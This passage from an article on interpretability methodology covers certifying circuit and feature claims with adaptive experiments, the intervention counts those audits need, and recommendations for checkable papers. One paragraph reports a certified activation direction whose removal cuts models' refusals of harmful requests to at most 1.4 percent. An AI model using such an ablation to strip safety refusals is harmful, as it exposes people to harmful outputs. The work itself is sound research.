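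The cost depends on how different the experiment's results would be if the claim were false. Let $D^*$ be the average evidence per trial, under the best experimental plan, against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out. If $D^* = 0$, some false alternative is impossible to tell apart from the truth, and no number of trials can certify the claim. If $D^*$ is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs an average of at least

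$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. He and colleagues prove that an adaptive experiment can approach this minimum as $\alpha$ becomes very small.

Two of their networks illustrate the case where $D^*$ is zero. One contains feedback and the other does not, but at a certain delay they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Repeating this input–output test a million times would not distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

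For a claim that some set of heads succeeds more often than a threshold $\tau$, the evidence per trial depends on the success rate $\mu$ of the best set:

$$D^* = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau} .$$

The best pair of heads in one GPT-2 seed model had a success rate of 0.963. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $D^*$ is about 0.028, so a certificate requires at least 106 interventions on average. In another seed model, the best pair's success rate was 0.905, which raises the minimum to about 21,000. The circuits are the same size and both success rates exceed $\tau$, but the second certificate requires about 200 times as many interventions because 0.905 is so close to the threshold. In simulated audits, the actual number of interventions was between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

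The wording of a claim also affects how much work it takes to confirm. A researcher can confirm that at most three heads are needed by finding one set of three that works, but confirming that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every individual head and every pair.

He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using three tasks that included IOI and recalling capital cities. Before each audit, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets of heads and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set was sufficient, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions each. For 89 percent of these, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. Ruling out every single head in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

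Each audit was run only once. The theory limits the chance of error for each claim separately, so a few of the more than 200 certificates could still be false. When retested on a separate sample of prompts, every certified set exceeded its threshold again.

Certificates of this kind can avoid the problem of non-unique circuits because they show only that some circuit of a given size is sufficient, not that it is the only one. Two researchers can certify different sets of three heads in the same model and both be right.

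The same applies to the refusal of harmful requests. In five models, using 120 to 200 trials per model, He and colleagues certified that there is a single direction whose removal from the activations would prevent refusals on more than 90 percent of harmful requests. Removing the certified direction lowered refusal rates from between 65 and 91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. The result would hold even if another researcher found a different direction. He and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase, and the result depends on that definition.

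A certificate covers only the inputs and interventions in the experiment. Running more trials with the same IOI sentence templates would give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but would not test whether the same heads matter in differently worded sentences.

### What a checkable paper would contain

Other researchers can check a finding more easily if the paper states what would count against it. The recommendations from Méloux and colleagues and from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, and the audit procedure from He and colleagues, suggest including the following in the paper.

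1. **The exact claim.** The paper names the model, checkpoint and range of inputs, and states whether the claim concerns a correlation, a prediction or a causal effect. It also states whether the claim is about one latent, a subspace, a set of heads or a general algorithm.
2. **The materials for recomputation.** These include the code, data and seeds, as well as the rule and threshold for matching features or selecting edges.
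3. **The variation between re-analyses.** For an SAE feature, this means its reappearance across several SAE seeds. For a circuit, it means the overlap and error across at least 100 resampled datasets, together with the circuit's size. Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the strength of the intervention and disclosing whether the circuit appears only under particular settings.
4. **The controls.** The paper gives the results of the same analysis on a suitable random network, and compares each ablation with random ablations in the same layers.
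5. **A test on fresh inputs.** The researchers choose the success criterion before they run this test, and report every claim they tested, including those that failed.
6. **The remaining alternatives.** If several circuits or dictionaries fit equally well, the paper describes the whole set. If the researchers considered only a short list of explanations, it states that restriction as an assumption.

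Not every study needs all of these checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Some checks, such as resampling prompts with saved scores, take little compute.

Training many SAEs takes more compute, but a researcher who can train only one can make a narrower claim, such as "This latent responds to legal citations, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting them." Testing this claim requires fresh legal text and a comparison with removing other latents that fire equally often. The researcher would need a second SAE only to make the broader claim that the model represents legal citations with this feature.
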